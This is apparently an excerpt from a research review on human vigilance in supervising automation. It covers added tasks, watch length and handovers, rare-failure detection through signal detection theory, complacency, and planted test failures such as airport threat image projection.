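The best evidence that extra work harms vigilance comes from tasks that make people hold material in memory throughout the watch. Helton and Russell (2011), in *Working memory load and the vigilance decrement*, had 745 people watch for targets among letters and numbers. Some had to remember verbal or spatial material at the same time, while others did matching tasks with nothing to remember. Responses slowed more over time and sensitivity fell further in the people with a memory load, whether the material was verbal or spatial.

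Depletion theorists predict this, and the experiment was large. But it doesn't contradict the driving result, because a memory load takes up part of a person's capacity throughout the watch, while a question about January is over in seconds. Underload theorists could also point out that the watch in such experiments is usually short and fast, so people have little idle time for the extra task to fill.

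The kind of material the supervisor has to remember may matter too. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes a 2004 experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman in which people watched for dots in certain positions while remembering either the location or the colour of other objects. Sensitivity fell over the watch when they had to remember locations but not when they had to remember colours. Both memory tasks used vision, and remembering locations was the easier of the two, so the decline seems to have occurred because watching for the dots and remembering locations both required spatial information. Only 12 people took part.

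Helton and Russell tested the same idea by interrupting a vigilance task for just under two minutes and varying what people did in the gap. Their 521 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of the screen. Sensitivity rose in students who rested completely and fell in those who were not interrupted. The other three groups fell between these two. From best to worst, they were students who had matched letters from memory, students who had watched for a letter, and students who had matched positions from memory. Helton and Russell had predicted that people would do worse after tasks that had more in common with the vigilance task, and the results fit. They calculated that only 2 of the 120 possible orders would fit the prediction this well.

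That figure overstates the evidence. Almost any theory would predict that the people who never stopped would come last, and few theorists would be surprised that rest came first. With those two places fixed, the three remaining tasks can fall in six orders, two of which fit the prediction, so chance would produce a match one time in three. The differences among those three tasks were also small. The experiment supports avoiding tasks that resemble the watch, but not very strongly.

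### Handing back control

Periodic manual control has one well-known success. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated engine task. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, people took it over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. In a third condition, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

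In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected few of the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that had the chance to take over detected significantly more, even though the automation was running the engines again.

These participants already had two manual tasks, so they were probably not short of things to do, although underload theorists often count the result as support. Their detection was also poor from the beginning, which looks more like complacency than a decline over time. Managing the engines by hand may have reminded them what a failure looks like, or made them trust the automation less. If so, manual control should help busy supervisors as well as idle ones, but less where the supervisor already knows exactly how the system fails. The results also suggest that designers can reserve manual control for people whose monitoring has slipped,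 if they can measure monitoring performance.

Being responsible for the controls may help people stay attentive even when automation handles most of the task. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) periodically asked 16 experienced Boeing 747 pilots what they were thinking about during simulated flights. At the aircraft's highest level of automation, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 21% of the time in the flying role and 41% in the monitoring role. Both roles then consisted largely of watching the same automation, and pilots spent similar amounts of time talking or operating equipment in each. Casner and Schooler suggest that being the monitor makes a pilot feel less involved. They did not compare how many failures pilots caught in the two roles, so the study does not show whether the extra attention improves detection.

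### Busy when the failure comes

In 1972, while the crew of an Eastern Air Lines flight tried to work out why a landing gear indicator had not lit up, the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades. The indicator's bulb had burned out. Airlines responded by making one pilot responsible for monitoring while the other flies, and by requiring the monitoring pilot to call out as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

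The 16 pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed 35 of 142 callouts, although they averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience and had an experimenter sitting behind them. They made 82% of the callouts that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment.

Callouts did not become less reliable over each flight segment. But the segments averaged only 16.5 minutes, and other duties interrupted the watch every few minutes, so this is weak evidence against depletion.

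The other duties reduced mind-wandering, as underload theorists would hope. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 10% of the time when they had something else to do and 43% when they did not. But they also missed more callouts when busy. An activity can therefore keep supervisors alert and thinking about the job, yet make them miss a failure that occurs while they are doing it.

Daydreaming was not always harmful. On approaches, where the pilots had gaps between one assigned altitude and the next, they did most of their daydreaming in the gaps and missed few callouts because of it. On arrivals, where each altitude followed directly from the last, they made 68% of the callouts that came before a report of unrelated thoughts, compared with 91% of those that came before a report of being on task. So a designer need not fill every quiet minute. But the pilots did not time their other duties as carefully.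 They were busy with them at 19% of the moments when a callout was due, only slightly less than the 22% of moments overall, so the designer has to keep other duties away from the moments when callouts are due.

A simple calculation shows how much an added activity must help in order to be worth its interruptions. Suppose the activity occupies the supervisor for a share b of the time, and that the supervisor detects a share d₀ of failures without the activity and d₁ while doing it. For the activity to break even, detection the rest of the time has to rise by

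b(d₀ − d₁) / (1 − b).

With the pilots' figures, d₀ is 82% and d₁ is 42%. An activity that keeps the supervisor busy 19% of the time then has to raise detection between interruptions by about 9 percentage points. Eight questions in 45 minutes, at perhaps ten seconds each, take up 3% of the time and have to raise it by just over 1 percentage point.

Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions raised detection by 3.4 points, but no hazard arrived during a question. If hazards had arrived at random, and questions had affected the drivers as badly as duties affected the pilots, the gain would have been nearer 2 points. This estimate is rough because Casner and Schooler observed the pilots' interruptions rather than assigning them, so the busy moments may have been harder anyway. Questions are also less likely to make a supervisor miss a failure that stays visible, because the supervisor can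 still catch it after answering.

### Waiting until attention lapses

A better-timed activity might help more with fewer interruptions. *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes an experiment by St. John and Risser, who interrupted a 45-minute watch each time someone missed a target. Some people heard a ring tone, and others had to put three or four spoken digits in order. Misses fell by about 30% in every case, including with the ring tone, so the benefit may have come from being alerted rather than from having something to think about. Digits that arrived while a target was on the screen interfered with detection.

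A real system could not wait for a miss, because to detect that the supervisor had missed a failure, it would first have to detect the failure. St. John and Risser used misses as a stand-in for physiological signs that someone's attention had drifted. But a sound after every miss also gives people feedback on their performance, and in two of Robison's experiments feedback alone reduced the decline. Feedback could therefore have produced some of the improvement.

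French and colleagues then tried a similar tone and mental task at random times. Their 16 participants watched video from two street junctions for suspicious behaviour, and the interruptions made no reliable difference. The job was quiet, with workload rated at about 34 out of 100, so underload theorists would have expected extra activity to help. But each person had only about six targets to find every 15 minutes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Carretta and French (2012) report that in earlier studies an added mental task worked better when physiological signs of inattention triggered it. Designers without such sensors have to use a schedule, and the result with random timing suggests that this may not help.

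### When the activity becomes routine

An added duty can also lose its value as people get used to it. In Grier's inspection task, the students who pressed a key for nearly every item raised far more false alarms. Similarly, a supervisor who has to give the same response hundreds of times could end up clicking on each aircraft but no longer looking at it. Deliberate friction in AI tools, such as a button that people must press before an agent continues, carries the same risk.

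The air traffic study gives a more hopeful result, since clicking helped, though only after the students had practised it for a long time. Perhaps clicking took effort away from the watch at first, then needed less effort as it became familiar. If so, practice has two opposing effects, because it makes the duty easier but eventually lets people do it without thinking. Four weeks of scenarios with 16 students is not enough to show when the second effect outweighs the first.

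Altitude callouts show what may happen to an added duty after years of use. They were introduced to keep the monitoring pilot involved, but the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed a quarter of them. The pilots' minds also wandered as much at the start of a flight segment as later, perhaps because they already knew when something would need their attention. When another specialist proposed having pilots actively monitor more of the aircraft's instruments, Casner and Schooler pointed out that a formal duty to monitor altitude had not prevented the missed callouts or the mind wandering.

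Varying the activity should slow the process down, because a question whose answer changes each time requires some thought, unlike a click. For an added duty, the designer can ask the supervisor to report something about the item, such as where an aircraft is heading, and check some of the answers. But that makes the duty longer and more demanding, which brings back the risk that the supervisor will be busy at the wrong moment.

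### A provisional rule

Mishler and Chen noticed that in earlier research, the extra tasks that helped people were occasional and did not overlap with the main task, while the harmful ones tended to be continuous and to load memory. Truck drivers drove better in a simulator when they had a short voice exchange every 15 minutes, and trivia questions helped drivers on long, monotonous drives. Talking on a phone made drivers worse at spotting hazards. In most of the driving studies, participants were steering, so the results are only a partial guide to supervision.

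Together with the experiments above, this suggests that an added task should take a few seconds, come no more often than every few minutes, and leave the supervisor nothing to remember afterwards. It should not draw the supervisor's eyes away from where failures appear, and the supervisor should be free to abandon it the moment something looks wrong.

No experiment described here has tested the whole rule, and the support for its parts is uneven.

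| Part of the rule | Has anyone tested it directly? |
|---|---|
| Keep it short and infrequent | No. It rests on comparing different studies and on the break-even calculation. Mishler and Chen used only one frequency |
| Keep the eyes where failures appear | Partly. Mishler and Chen compared tasks that did and did not need vision, but the questions also differed in subject |
| Leave nothing to remember | Yes, for memory loads that last throughout a laboratory watch. Nobody here tested an occasional question with and without something to remember |
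| Let the supervisor abandon it | No. It follows from how often the pilots missed callouts while busy |

The rule does not cover manual control, which takes minutes at a time and probably works differently. A supervisor running one system by hand may monitor the others poorly. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) note in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* that people can monitor automation poorly when they have other tasks at the same time. A designer who hands one system back to the supervisor should therefore choose a quiet period or have someone else watch the rest.

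Before adopting any added activity, the designer should test it on watches of normal length, with planted failures both during the activity and between bouts of it. A trial with failures only between bouts, like Mishler and Chen's, measures the activity's benefit but not how much it distracts the supervisor from failures. The trial should also run for weeks, because an activity that helps on the first day may become habitual and stop helping within a month.

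## Setting the length of a watch and its breaks

Depletion theorists favour short watches because rest restores capacity, and underload theorists favour them because a change breaks the monotony. If the benefit comes from change, brief spoken questions like those Mishler and Chen asked their drivers may work as partial breaks, even though they interrupt a watch for a few seconds rather than end it.

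A benefit from breaks therefore doesn't show which account is right. Varying what people do during the break is more informative. If they need recovery, doing nothing should help more than a demanding task, but if they need change, a demanding task should help as long as it differs from the watch. The answer also affects cost, because supervisors can do other work between watches only if change is enough.

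### How quickly detection falls

*Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993) cites Teichner's 1974 finding that, on a wide range of laboratory tasks, at least half of the decline occurred in the first 15 minutes of a watch and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes.

If these figures apply, a 30-minute limit protects detection less than it seems to. Suppose detection falls steadily from 90% to 80% over the first 30 minutes and then stays there. A supervisor would average 85% over a 30-minute watch and 81% over a two-hour watch. The limit raises the average by about four percentage points, but the supervisor still goes through the full decline before the watch ends. To keep detection at 85% or above throughout, the designer would have to end the watch after 15 minutes.

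The timing of the decline differs greatly between tasks. When Jerison asked observers to watch three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal onward. In Greenlee's driving simulator, most of the decline came within 20 minutes. Wohleber's students, monitoring four quiet aircraft, maintained their accuracy for 45 minutes. Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 places to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed signals throughout.

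Part of the difference may come from how long a failure stays visible. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out that no stimulus in See's meta-analysis lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so a moment's inattention could cause an observer to miss it. An airport screener, however, can stop the belt or run it back. In bag screening and other inspection work, where the object usually stays put, detection sometimes falls as early as in the laboratory, sometimes later and sometimes not at all. For example, inspectors looking for noxious weeds from the air got worse over several hours, but those doing a self-paced electrical test did not get worse over four hours.

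People may also spend less time watching than they spend at their post. Speed and colleagues cite Craig's observation that inspectors in the field often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a stretch, presumably because they have other tasks. Even in laboratory watches, observers can relax between items that appear at regular intervals, and performance got worse when Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular. Designers should therefore measure a watch from the supervisor's last real pause, which may be much more recent than the start of the shift.

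### Rest or a change of task

In Helton and Russell's 2015 experiment with interrupted watches, the students who rested recovered completely. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, their sensitivity rose from 0.86 to 0.91, slightly above the whole sample's starting average of 0.90. Sensitivity fell from 0.87 to 0.83 among students who continued without a break.

Helton and Russell also ran a smaller experiment with 266 students. In it, students who switched to watching for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds lost as much sensitivity as those who never stopped, whereas the same switch prevented the loss in the larger experiment. Rest gave the best sensitivity and response times in both experiments.

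Helton and Russell argue that underload theorists can't easily explain this, because watching a countdown on a screen is no more stimulating than doing a memory task. An underload theorist could answer that the resting students were free to daydream and came back less bored. Helton and Russell reply that daydreaming would not explain how the other tasks ranked, but those tasks differed little in their effects.

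The watches were also very short. In the larger experiment, students watched for about three and a half minutes before the break, and their final test lasted less than two minutes. Neither experiment shows how much rest a supervisor needs after half an hour, or how long the benefit lasts.

The countdown is a useful detail for designers because, as Helton and Russell note, people who don't know when a break will end have to keep watching for the end, so the break becomes another watch. A supervisor on call during a break is in much the same position.

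Ariga and Lleras made the best-known case for briefly switching tasks in 2011. They proposed that a goal fades when a person holds it in mind for too long, and that briefly dropping it and then resuming it restores it. According to the University of Illinois' *Give Me a Break* (2011), they tested 84 people in four groups on a repetitive task lasting about an hour. Performance didn't decline in the group that switched away from the task twice to recall digits they had been keeping in memory, but it did in the other three. It declined steeply among people who kept the digits in memory until the end of the task.

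A few seconds of recalling digits is unlikely to restore depleted resources, so this result would be good evidence against depletion if it were reliable. Two later studies did not support it. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people and found an equally large decline with and without brief switches. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014), in *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement*, had people judge the lengths of lines. Switches made no difference, while a rest break reversed the decline. A second rest break did not, so breaks may not keep restoring performance across a day of short watches.

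Helton and Russell, who favour the depletion theory, worked on both of these studies, so an attempt by independent researchers would be valuable. Still, the experiment with 498 people deserves more weight than Ariga and Lleras's, which had only about 21 in each group.

A longer change of task may still help. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph and colleagues (2017) had some people rest in the middle of a watch and others do a different, demanding task that also used spatial abilities. Responses slowed less with either break, and accuracy was the same with or without one. A simple depletion theory would predict that the demanding task made performance worse. The simplest version of mind-wandering theory is also hard to reconcile with *Short Intervention during Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, which reports that brief interventions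 helped even though people's minds wandered as much as before.

A designer who has no data from the post should plan for real rest, which has the most consistent support. If supervisors have to work between watches, the work should differ from watching a display.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another duty. American screeners have worked for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. Speed and colleagues write that the origin of the American limit is unclear, and Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020) say the European limit lacks a clear empirical basis.

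Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 71 professional screeners inspect images for 60 minutes, either without a pause or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not fall in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners needed to warm up. However, the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

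According to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), each screener took the test twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one in eight. Real threats are far rarer, and airports insert fictional threats into only about 1% to 4% of images. The experiment therefore can't show how screeners would perform during an hour in which they found almost nothing.

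Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes while 19 others kept to about 20. The two groups detected almost the same share of fictional threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection fell with time only when screeners inspected many images a minute. As a session went on, the screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for manual search.

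Neither monotony nor depletion explains this pattern well. If monotony caused the decline, detection should have fallen most in quiet periods. Depletion explains why detection fell under high load, but not why screeners sped up. Buser and colleagues prefer a theory by Rubinstein, in which people protect their capacity by working faster and reporting fewer threats. Like opportunity-cost theory, Rubinstein's theory treats the decline as a change in how people use their effort.

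The field study doesn't establish that an hour is safe. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired, so some of the data from late in a session came from people who felt able to continue. On average, screeners said that it became hard to go on after 39 minutes and that the best session length was 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes if trials at other airports and at noisier checkpoints give similar results. Differences between individual screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, load, date and hour of the day combined.

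An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez also found a decline only under high load, but the size of that decline is uncertain. Buser and colleagues describe it as a fall from 94% to 87% over 30 minutes, while Buser's thesis gives it as two percentage points. Speed and colleagues planned to test about 240 American screeners for two hours without a break, but their employer, Sandia National Laboratories (2019), said it could not share the results.

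So bag screeners do not generally get worse after 20 minutes, contrary to the convention. But the screeners in the field study had up to 20 seconds to decide about each bag, so the finding does not justify lengthening watches in which failures disappear within a second or two.

### Covering one post all day

Suppose a post needs a supervisor around the clock. With three eight-hour shifts, one person is on duty at a time, and there are three handovers a day. If each person instead watches for 20 minutes and then has 40 minutes off, three people must be on duty at once, and there are 72 handovers a day. The employer pays for nine shifts a day instead of three, and each person spends 2 hours and 40 minutes of a shift watching.

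If a watch lasts w minutes and the time off lasts r minutes, the post needs (w + r)/w people on duty and is handed over 1,440/w times a day. With 20 minutes on and 10 off, three people can cover two posts, but each post has 72 handovers a day. With 40 on and 20 off, the staffing is the same and each post has 36 handovers.

Airports rotate screeners so that they keep working during breaks from the X-ray machine. Between sessions, screeners help passengers prepare their bags, check people at the metal detector or search bags by hand. Rotation requires other work nearby, and even then the move takes time. According to Buser's thesis, screeners who inspect images in a separate room lose time going to and from the checkpoint, which is one reason airports want longer sessions.

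### What is lost at a handover

When one person takes over from another, gaps in knowledge and attention probably matter more than the time spent walking. The person leaving may know things the display doesn't show, for example that one system has been slow for ten minutes or that a strange reading turned out to be harmless. A newcomer who never saw the normal level may mistake a slow drift for normal behaviour. Each person may also briefly assume that the other is watching.

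Bag screeners mostly avoid this problem because each bag is unrelated to the one before. The airport studies therefore can't show how much harm frequent handovers would do when someone is supervising aircraft, or AI agents whose tasks run for hours.

The table continues the invented example in which detection falls from 90% to 80% over 30 minutes. It assumes everyone starts fresh. The last two columns show average detection if a newcomer detects nothing in the first minute or the first two minutes.

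| Length of watch | Handovers a day | No loss at handover | First minute lost | First two minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 minutes | 72 | 86.7% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 85.0% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 82.5% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 hours | 12 | 81.3% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 80.3% | 80.1% | 79.9% |

If no monitoring time is lost at handovers, the shortest watch is best. If each handover loses a minute, the best length is between 20 and 30 minutes. If each loses two minutes, short watches do more harm than good, at least until the tiredness of a long shift, which the example leaves out, begins to matter. With 20-minute watches, cutting the loss from two minutes to one raises average detection by 4.5 points. These results apply to failures that vanish quickly. If a failure stays visible, the person taking over may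 find it a little later.

To reduce the loss at a handover, the two supervisors can watch together for a while, and the one leaving can write down anything unusual and stay until any open problem is resolved. An overlap of two minutes at each of 72 daily handovers adds almost two and a half hours of staff time a day.

### Choosing a length from the post's own data

When vigilance declines and how much a handover disrupts supervision both depend on the job, so the designer has to measure them in that job, using planted failures if real ones are too rare.

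1. Run some watches well beyond the current limit, with a second person covering the post in case the first misses something. Watches of 20 minutes can't show what happens in the 30th. Assign the lengths at random, and if supervisors may stop early, record when and why they do.

2. For each planted failure, note how many minutes into the watch it came, how busy the post was and whether the supervisor caught it. Then work out detection for each five minutes of the watch, separately for busy and quiet periods. Track false alarms as well, because if they fall along with detection, new instructions may be a cheaper remedy than shorter watches.

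3. Combine the results from all the supervisors. Buser's thesis recommends about 100 planted threats per screener for a minimally reliable score, and at the rate in the field study that would take about six weeks. A curve for each person would take far longer. Even in the combined data, 100 planted failures in a five-minute block leave a margin of error of about 7 points either way when detection is near 85%. With 400, the margin is about 3.5.

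4. Plant some failures in the first few minutes after a handover, including slow ones that began during the previous watch. Compare detection there with detection a little later.

5. Calculate average detection for each possible length, as in the table, and choose the longest watch that comes close to the best average and stays acceptable in its final minutes. If most of the decline comes in the first five minutes, no practical length will prevent it, and the designer should change the display or the load instead. If detection hardly declines at all, let the supervisors' comfort set the limit.

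6. Try the chosen length with rest between watches and with other duties between watches, and compare detection at the start of the next watch. Continue to the end of the shift, because the fifth break may not restore detection as well as the first.

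## Preparing supervisors for failures that almost never happen

Even a rested, alert supervisor on a short watch can miss most failures because failures are rare. Nearly every odd reading turns out to be harmless, so a supervisor who wants to be right as often as possible will treat the next one as harmless too.

### How rarity raises the criterion

Signal detection theory shows how large the effect can be. Even if their attention never flags, the supervisor in the invented inspection example, who has a sensitivity (d′) of 3, still has to choose a response criterion, c. The best criterion minimizes the total loss from misses and false alarms.

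Let p be the failure rate, and let a miss cost k times as much as a false alarm. Before the supervisor looks at an item, the odds are (1 − p) to p that it is normal. Reporting it is worthwhile only if the evidence overcomes those odds, after an allowance for the costs. A faulty item therefore has to be at least β times as likely as a normal one to produce that evidence, where

β = (1 − p) / (p × k).

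In the standard version of the theory, the evidence from both kinds of item follows a normal curve with the same spread. Evidence exactly at the criterion is then e^(c × d′) times as likely to appear when the item is faulty. Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives

c = ln β / d′.

The supervisor catches a share H of the failures and reports a share F of the normal items by mistake:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

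Here Φ reverses the function z, turning a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion.

Suppose first that 5% of events are failures and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. Then β is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Its logarithm is 2.944, and dividing that by 3 gives a criterion of 0.981. The supervisor catches Φ(1.5 − 0.981) = Φ(0.519), or 70%, of failures.

If only one event in 10,000 is a failure, β rises to 9,999, its logarithm to 9.210 and the criterion to 3.070. The same supervisor catches about 6% of failures (Φ(1.5 − 3.070) = Φ(−1.570)). If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, β falls to 99.99, its logarithm to 4.605 and the criterion to 1.535. The supervisor then catches about 49% of failures (Φ(−0.035)).

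| Failure rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | c | Failures caught | Normal events reported by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 19 | 0.981 | 70% | 0.65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 3.070 | 6% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.99 | 1.535 | 49% | 0.12% |

A million events at the lower rate include 100 failures. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a supervisor using the best criterion catches six of the failures and raises two or three false alarms. With the criterion that suited a 5% rate, they would catch 70 but raise about 6,500 false alarms, a much worse result overall. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a supervisor using the best criterion catches 49 failures and raises about 1,200 false alarms. A miss would have to be more than 500 times as bad as a false alarm for the best criterion to bring detection back to 70%.

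Making failures easier to see gives a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than asking supervisors to be more cautious. If a clearer display raised d′ from 3 to 4.6 and a miss was still considered 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the supervisor would catch about 90% of failures and raise fewer than 500 false alarms in a million events.

These figures depend on the extreme ends of the normal curves, where real evidence may behave differently, and they assume that the supervisor knows the failure rate, so they are not forecasts. At 33 events a minute, 10,000 events take about five hours, so a shift could easily pass without a failure.

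Detection rates from driving simulators may not hold on the road, where dangerous cars are much rarer. In Greenlee's experiment and in Mishler and Chen's, about one car in 20 was dangerous. The driver in McWilliams and Ward's example is needed only once every 150 to 250 miles. If that driver judges a car every two seconds at 60 mph, only one car in 4,500 to 7,500 would matter. A detection rate of 94% in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of the rate on the road. A real driver may do better than implied by a calculation that treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, because a crash is far worse than a needless touch of the brake, but the experiments cannot show how much better.

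Comparisons between two designs may carry over from experiments to real work better than detection rates do, provided that one design makes failures easier to distinguish from normal operation. If it only makes people readier to report failures, its advantage could disappear when failures are hundreds of times rarer. This concern applies to Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions, which left drivers less reluctant to report hazards.

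### What people do when targets are rare

People shift in the direction the formula predicts. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target among similar objects and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% and misses rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it with road hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

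With a d′ of 3, and with misses and false alarms counted as equally bad, the best criterion would have produced miss rates of 7% and 51%. Wolfe's participants may have had a different sensitivity, but the comparison suggests that people do not always become as strict as the best criterion requires. Perhaps they treat misses as the worse error even when nobody tells them to.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a stricter criterion for reporting one, by a standardized difference of 1.80. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, indistinguishable from no change. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable advantage over novices.

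The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which often means journals have passed over weaker results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Designers most need evidence about very rare targets, but most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of displays and few went below 1%. The rate in cancer and airport screening is well below 1%.

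People seem to make two decisions that rarity can affect, namely how much evidence to require before calling an object a target and how long to keep looking. A supervisor who skims a long activity record and stops halfway may never see the failure, and then a reminder to report doubtful cases will not help.

Immediate feedback can make people more likely to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost every message confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. In a road-hazard experiment by Song and Wolfe, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Many supervisors rarely learn whether an uneventful decision was correct, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect on them.

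This need not conflict with Robison's finding that feedback can reduce the vigilance decrement, because his students saw a summary after each block. Caruso and colleagues found that summaries had no effect on the criterion, but all six of their estimates came from a single publication. Until there is more evidence, a designer should give supervisors periodic scores and tell them what they missed, but not congratulate them on each normal item.

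Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, without success.

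Changing the question worked better. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the object that most resembled the target, even when no target was present, and the effect disappeared. But this method flags an object in every display, and the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people decided whether the flagged object was the target. The approach might still suit a job in which a cheap, reliable test can check each flagged object.

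### Complacency

Rarity changes how a supervisor judges the evidence they have, while complacency means they have stopped collecting enough of it. Calling a supervisor complacent therefore requires a standard for how much they should check, given the automation's reliability. If the automation catches 999 malfunctions in 1,000 and the supervisor has other urgent work, occasional checks may be the right policy. A supervisor who follows that policy will still sometimes miss a malfunction, so a single miss doesn't show that they were complacent.

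A break should reduce the vigilance decrement, but complacency comes from experience with the automation, so a supervisor may return from a break as trusting as before. Seeing the automation fail should reduce complacency more than a break would.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence. In the study, 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, and had to catch any system malfunctions that the automation missed. The automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

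After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Time on the task alone cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups. Trust in excellent automation is not a full explanation either, because the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not.

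A simple underload account predicts the opposite of that last result, since people with nothing else to do should have been the most bored. Depletion theorists can explain why extra tasks did harm, but have more trouble explaining why varying reliability helped people doing the same work. The results fit better with the idea that people move attention to whatever seems to need it, and that automation no longer seems to need it after behaving the same way for 20 minutes.

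Participants in that experiment encountered repeated failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real supervision by including only one failure. More people detected it when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. But when people did a simple monitoring task by itself, a late failure was no harder to detect.

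When a session contains only one failure, participants can't learn from an earlier one what to look for or how far to trust the system. But misses in the last ten minutes could reflect a vigilance decrement, complacency or both, because by then participants have spent longer watching and have seen the automation work for longer. Most real systems also fail far less often than once per session.

To keep supervisors checking good automation, a designer can have them take manual control periodically, or leave the automation alone and plant artificial failures for them to find. Both are substitutes for making the automation itself unreliable every ten minutes, which would hardly be practical.

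### Planting failures

Airports have for years used threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message reveals that it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe three purposes: showing screeners threats more often, giving them feedback, and measuring their performance. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum score has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the machine.

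The formula shows how much planted failures can help in principle. Suppose one event in 10,000 is a real failure and the designer plants an artificial failure in one of every 100 events. A supervisor who cannot tell them apart and wants to catch both should behave as if failures made up about 1% of events. If d′ is 3 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, this raises detection of real failures from 6% to 49%, almost the same effect as treating a miss as 100 times as bad. At 4%, the top of the range airports use, detection reaches 67%.

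False alarms also rise, to about 1,200 in a million events when 1% of events are planted failures and to more than 5,000 when 4% are. The planted failures make the supervisor act as if real failures were more common than they are. That is an improvement only if missing a real failure is worse than the supervisor's ordinary behaviour implies.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls. One real display in ten contained a T. In one block, the students saw only real displays. In another, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 real ones or grouped in the middle. All of the scattered displays contained a T, as did half of the grouped ones. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the real displays.

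Scattering targets keeps the supervisor on the real job and lets the designer follow performance over time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also notes that the benefit of grouping targets wears off within a few dozen displays.

False alarms in Becker's experiment were too rare to show whether the students saw targets better or had become more willing to report them. Chen and Howe's results suggest greater willingness to report. They told participants that they would add fake targets, which raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. They then compared one reader working this way with the usual system of two readers. Hits and false alarms both tended to rise, without a convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

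Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, participants' criteria seemed to shift even though they knew about the fakes, so a designer may not need to deceive anyone about the practice, as long as people cannot pick out the individual fakes.

### What feedback adds

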